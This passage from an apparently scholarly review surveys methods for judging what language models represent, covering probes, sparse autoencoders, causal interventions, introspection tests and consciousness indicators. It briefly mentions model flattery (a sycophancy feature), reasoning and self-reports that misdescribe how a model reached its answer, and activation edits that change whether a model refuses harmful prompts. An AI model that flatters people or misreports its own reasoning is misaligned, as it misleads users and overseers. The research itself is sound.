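According to Chalmers, most theories of what a state represents rely on one or both of Harding's first two conditions, information and use. He finds that current methods fall short in different ways:

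- Researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't name the Eiffel Tower, so the edit had not produced one stable belief.
- A probe for a proposition needs examples with known truth values. These are easy to produce for a board game and hard to produce for most real situations.
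- Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of propositions in advance, but they find concepts such as "Australia" and "hot" more readily than the proposition that Australia is hot. Some features may not be concepts at all. A sycophancy feature could be active whenever a model flatters someone, even if the model has no concept of flattery.
- Written reasoning comes in whole sentences, but it can misdescribe how a model reached its answer, and it probably leaves a lot out.

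Feng and colleagues (2024) came closer to a thought log by combining probes. One found names, another found countries, and a third detected which name the model had bound to which country. Together they recovered statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method worked in small artificial worlds. Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes from belief-like states to goals.

Many philosophers think that what a system's states refer to depends partly on its surroundings, so even a complete record of its activations might not settle what they refer to. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, a person on another planet is internally just like someone on Earth, but the clear liquid there is a different chemical, so that person's word "water" refers to something else. Chalmers suggests either giving the interpreter facts about the environment or recording content that doesn't depend on those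 facts, such as "the clear liquid around here".

Beckmann and Queloz also start inside, but they ask about understanding and specify the internal structure that each of three levels requires.

| Level | Internal structure required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | A feature that responds to one thing under many descriptions and that the model uses | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
| Facts | Learned connections between features, or a state that the model updates as the situation changes | A link from the bridge to San Francisco; the Othello board |
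| Principles | A compact circuit that works out the answers for a whole class of inputs | The circles used for addition modulo 113 |

According to Beckmann and Queloz, MLPs store most of the connections needed for facts. In an idealised case, the first half of an MLP combines "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into a single feature. A threshold then removes weak, accidental signals, and the second half activates features for "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937". They suggest that a feature for the year 1900 could block the link to San Francisco, since the bridge did not exist then, but they know of no test of this idea.

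A circuit can be general without reaching the level of principles. For example, two attention heads can complete repeated sequences such as "Aunt Sally". The earlier head marks "Sally" as the word that follows "Aunt", and the later head finds that mark when "Aunt" appears again. This works even on random tokens. Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as understanding a principle, because the circuit doesn't connect any facts. So we can't tell a circuit's level from its structure without also knowing what its inputs stand for.

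One objection is that researchers may recover information from a system that doesn't understand it. A climate model simulates jet streams without having a variable for them, and a suitable classifier could detect them, but we wouldn't say the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz give three replies for Othello-GPT. Linear probes can read the board state from it, the directions representing neighbouring squares lie close together, and editing the represented board changes the model's moves. The closeness of the directions is the weakest evidence, because a fainter version of this pattern appeared even when researchers trained probes on random transformations of the move lists. The edits are stronger evidence but don't fully answer the objection, since altering the winds in a climate model would also change its simulated weather.

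The examples in the table also rely on structures that a model learned in training. They don't show whether a model can work out a new principle while answering a question. The main test of this is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which the model has to infer each puzzle's rule from a few examples. The corpus is a behavioural test, so even this approach can't rely on internal analysis alone.

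### Proposals that start from behaviour

Friedman and Duede think researchers should study behaviour first, and they borrow two examples from neuroscience. Studying an ostrich feather in isolation wouldn't lead anyone to discover flight. The second example is weakly electric fish, which locate objects with an electric field. Researchers had studied how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

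Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as a language model's environment. They would vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. In an experiment of this kind, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models for opinions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated the question or read about it, both their opinions and their choices had shifted significantly. This matters for anyone using a model in long conversations, whether or not the model has beliefs.

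On this approach, success means passing severe tests, which a system without the ability being tested would almost certainly fail. Friedman and Duede accept that a result in one context may not hold in another, and they regard the slow progress this implies as appropriate caution. Their approach also does not determine whether the debates in Geng's experiment changed what the models represented as true, what they merely accepted for the purpose of answering, or only what they wrote.

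In *Position*, a paper on testing AI agents, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) make a similar case for systems that act over many steps. Two negotiators may win the same discount, one by finding shared values and the other by making threats, and the size of the discount doesn't show which method each used. Cherep and colleagues recommend observing agents, changing their environment and inferring their strategies from their actions.

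Cherep and colleagues give an example from walking robots. On the usual tests, a simple controller that repeats a fixed rhythm was competitive with controllers trained by trial and error. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained controllers became much worse, while the simple one kept working because it didn't use the sensors. The researchers had found a difference in mechanism without examining the controllers' internals. But this method can't distinguish strategies that respond alike to every change researchers have tried. Cherep and colleagues add that failing to detect an ability doesn't prove it's absent, and they describe their approach as complementary to internal analysis.

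### Proposals that join levels

Lyre lists five ways to test whether a system's words have meaning for it: measuring its performance, examining its mechanisms, applying philosophical theories of meaning to it, asking for its reports about itself, and asking it to explain its own performance. Different inner processes could produce the same performance or self-reports, and self-explanations help only if there is reason to trust them. Writing in early 2024, Lyre considered the mechanisms too opaque to settle the matter and so relied mainly on theories of meaning. Lyre concluded that language models' words have a decent functional grounding, a weak social one and only an indirect causal connection to the world.

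Theories of meaning can't replace the other tests, because they only define what to look for. Lyre's strongest argument is that language models develop world models, and the best evidence for that comes from examining their internal mechanisms. Researchers can now do this far better than in early 2024, which weakens the case for putting theory first.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) organises methods by three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry them out. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two numbers, for example, the problem is to find their sum, the steps include calculating several remainders, and 28 neurons in one layer perform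 much of the calculation.

Analysis at the computational level can yield predictions that would be hard to get from a list of neurons. For example, a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even if likelihood is irrelevant to the task. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 but 17% when there were 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words. GPT-4 is an old model, so the effect may be smaller in current ones.

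Marr's levels help researchers choose methods, but they don't guarantee that findings at different levels describe the same process. GPT-4's counting errors fit what we know of its training, but they don't show how likelihood interferes with counting. Researchers could look for a connection by changing the model's internal signal for a likely answer and testing whether its count also changes.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, focus on a mistake they call the ascription fallacy. People commit it when they conclude from the match between an AI system's outputs and human ones that the theory explaining human performance also explains the system's. Their main example is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its creators present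 it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

As a control, Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models information about one of the experiments, a standard test of how people learn from rewards, without training them on people's choices. These models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Models without the extra training could also closely match human brain activity. Centaur's scores are therefore weak evidence that it shares human mechanisms.

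One proposal uses the Minimal Cognitive Grid to judge how plausible a system is as a model of human cognition. The grid rates how closely the system's structure and function resemble a human's, how general the system is, and how well its performance matches people's. A low rating wouldn't show that a system lacks semantic content. For example, GPT-J represents numbers on a helix, whether or not people do.

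### Observation, intervention and counterfactuals

A method can work well without supporting the claim that researchers base on it. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims about language models, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort such claims using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence on one rung doesn't justify claims on the rung above. They illustrate this with a model that refuses some requests.

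| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do certain activations go with refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer | Whether the layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new kinds of prompt |
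| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. What change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused refusal on this run | Whether the same change would work on other inputs |

In symbols, let $h$ be the activations at a layer and $y$ the outcome, refusal or compliance. Observation compares $p(y \mid h)$, the probability of refusal given the activations, with the overall probability $p(y)$. Intervention compares

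$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$$

with $p(y)$, where $do$ means that the researcher sets the activations to $\tilde{h}$ instead of waiting for them to occur. A counterfactual claim is about $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0)$, the outcome for one particular prompt $x_0$ if the activations had been $\tilde{h}$.

The difference between observing and intervening matters when two things share a cause. Suppose an early layer detects that a request is dangerous, and this causes both refusal and a certain pattern in a later layer. A probe on the later layer would predict refusal perfectly, but changing the pattern would not affect whether the model refuses.

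Averages can also hide what happens on particular prompts. Suppose an intervention raises the refusal rate from 40% to 60%. It may have turned compliance into refusal on 20% of the prompts and changed nothing else, or it may have turned compliance into refusal on 40% and refusal into compliance on another 20%. Only comparing responses to the same prompts with and without the intervention can distinguish these cases. Researchers can do this by rerunning a prompt with different activations, an advantage over studying people. It is harder to show that the change affected only the concept they named, so Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

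They place several popular methods lower on the ladder than the claims people use them to support. Showing that a feature's label predicts which texts will activate it is observation, and doesn't show that the feature has the effects the label suggests. Such labels can score well even on random structure. Disabling a circuit is an intervention, but it doesn't rule out other circuits that would explain the behaviour equally well.

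If the sentiment and topic of a text always change together in the data, a method can recover only a mixture of the two, and more data of the same kind won't help. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near. To separate sentiment from topic, researchers need texts in which sentiment changes and topic doesn't.

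Much of the evidence on truth directions comes from probes, so it is on the lowest rung. Replacing Texas with California in Claude's internal representations was an intervention, so that evidence is at least one rung higher.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong, but researchers could tell only because they had traced the circuit. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised a test in 2025 that avoids this problem by planting a known state in a model and asking whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure:

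1. Researchers give the model two scenarios that differ in one important respect, and record its activations just before it replies. Subtracting one set from the other gives a direction for the concept that differs.
2. In a new conversation, they explain that they may inject concepts into the model's network, and ask it to report any injection.
3. On some trials they add the direction to the activations, starting just before the text that announces the trial and continuing throughout the reply.
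4. They compare the replies with those on trials without an injection.

None of the production models wrongly reported an injection in 100 trials without one. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with an injection. These rates make a positive report much more informative than a negative one. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so a model is at least six times as likely to report an injection when there is one as when there isn't. A denial is almost as likely with an injection (80%) as without one (nearly 100%), so it is very weak evidence that there was no injection.

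Naming the injected concept is weaker evidence of self-monitoring than reporting that something was injected. Adding a direction for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread", as with the Golden Gate Bridge, so the model could give the right name without any self-monitoring. It is harder to explain a report of an injection this way, because a direction for bread has no direct connection with the idea of an injection.

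Other explanations remain possible. Steering might make a model more inclined to answer "yes", but Godet (2025) found that a model could still detect injections better than chance on a task without yes-or-no answers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reproduced the effect in open models and investigated whether the models inferred an injection because steering had made the text in front of them seem unusual. In that case, the models would be detecting odd text rather than an internal state.

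The low success rate may partly reflect a lack of practice. Rivera and Africa (2026) trained models briefly on the task, and the best results were 95.5% for detecting steering and 71.2% for identifying concepts not met in training, with no false alarms. Models can therefore learn to report planted states, but untrained models may still monitor themselves poorly, and a model trained in this way may not accurately report the weaker states that arise in normal use.

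### Awareness and consciousness

Researchers also combine behavioural and internal evidence to assess whether a system is conscious, but this is a separate question from what the system represents. A thermostat can represent the room as being at 60 degrees, and be wrong, without feeling warm or cold. Meeting all of Harding's conditions for representing something therefore does not show that a system has experiences.

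Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, propose assessing awareness instead of consciousness. They define awareness as a system's abilities to process, store and use information in pursuit of goals. They want an assessment to suit the system's domain, cover several dimensions, work at any scale from one robot to a swarm, predict performance, and let systems be compared by their abilities. The result is a profile of these abilities rather than a verdict. Assessing awareness in this sense is close to assessing component capabilities, and a system could have a rich profile whether or not it is conscious.

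*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 theories and perspectives on consciousness with 206 indicators. Some indicators are behavioural, such as solving unfamiliar visual puzzles. Others are internal, such as representing oneself differently from other things, or physical, such as being made of carbon compounds. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each indicator, and the model uses these estimates to update the probability of consciousness under each perspective. Overall, the evidence was against consciousness in language models from 2024, but not decisively. The evidence against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was much stronger.

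Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, arrange theories of consciousness by the level of description critical to each, from behaviour and computation to the whole organism in its environment. Their illustrative probabilities that current language models are conscious range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they weight the theories and read the evidence. They warn that this spread shows how sensitive the answer is to assumptions and is not an estimated range for the true probability. Better internal analysis could settle whether a model has a particular indicator, but not which theory is right.

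### Adding up evidence that overlaps

Shiller and colleagues simplify their calculations by assuming that the indicators are independent. When a behavioural test and an intervention support the same conclusion, making this assumption can make the combined evidence look stronger than it is. Bayes' rule gives the size of the overstatement. It multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by a ratio for each piece of evidence, the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

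In an example with invented numbers, a model either tracks what each character in a story has seen or uses a shortcut that works for one set of stories. Before any testing, the odds that it tracks what they have seen are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A model that tracks this would pass a behavioural test 90% of the time and one that uses the shortcut would pass 30% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds by 3.

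Researchers then edit the activations that seem to represent what a character saw, and the answer changes as predicted. If they use new stories, this would happen 80% of the time in a model that tracks and 20% of the time in one with a shortcut. The odds become

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{0.9}{0.3} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 3$$

If researchers reuse the stories from the behavioural test, the intervention provides weaker evidence. A model that passed the test by using a shortcut probably also has some internal state that determines its answers to those stories, and the edit may have changed that state. If the intervention then succeeded 50% of the time in such a model, the last ratio would fall from 4 to 0.8/0.5, or 1.6.

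| Evidence | Odds on tracking | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 20% |
| Passed test | 0.75 | 43% |
| Passed test and successful intervention on the same stories | 1.2 | 55% |
| Passed test and successful intervention on new stories | 3 | 75% |

A severe test could provide stronger evidence than both together. If only 5% of models with a shortcut would pass, a single pass multiplies the odds by 18 and raises the probability from 20% to 82% without any internal analysis. But researchers can design such a test only if they know which shortcuts to rule out. Internal analysis is most useful when they don't, because it can reveal a shortcut nobody had thought to test for.

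### Steps on which the proposals agree

The proposals still differ in emphasis. Friedman and Duede think that behaviour alone can answer many practical questions, while Chalmers wants a record of internal states. But most of them recommend the following steps, and none rules them out:

1. State which system the claim is about, which content or ability it concerns, and which inputs it covers. Chen and colleagues point out that a model with access to the internet is a different system from the model alone.
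2. Decide whether good performance would itself amount to the ability or would only be evidence of it.
3. List other ways in which the system could produce the same answers, and choose tests on which these would give different results.
4. Vary the wording, context and available tools, and include a system that lacks the supposed mechanism for comparison.
5. Before claiming that the system uses an internal state, change that state and check that the behaviour changes as predicted.
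6. Repeat the intervention on inputs that played no part in finding the state.
7. Limit the claim to the inputs tested and the rung of evidence reached, and don't treat a failure to find an ability as proof that the system lacks it.
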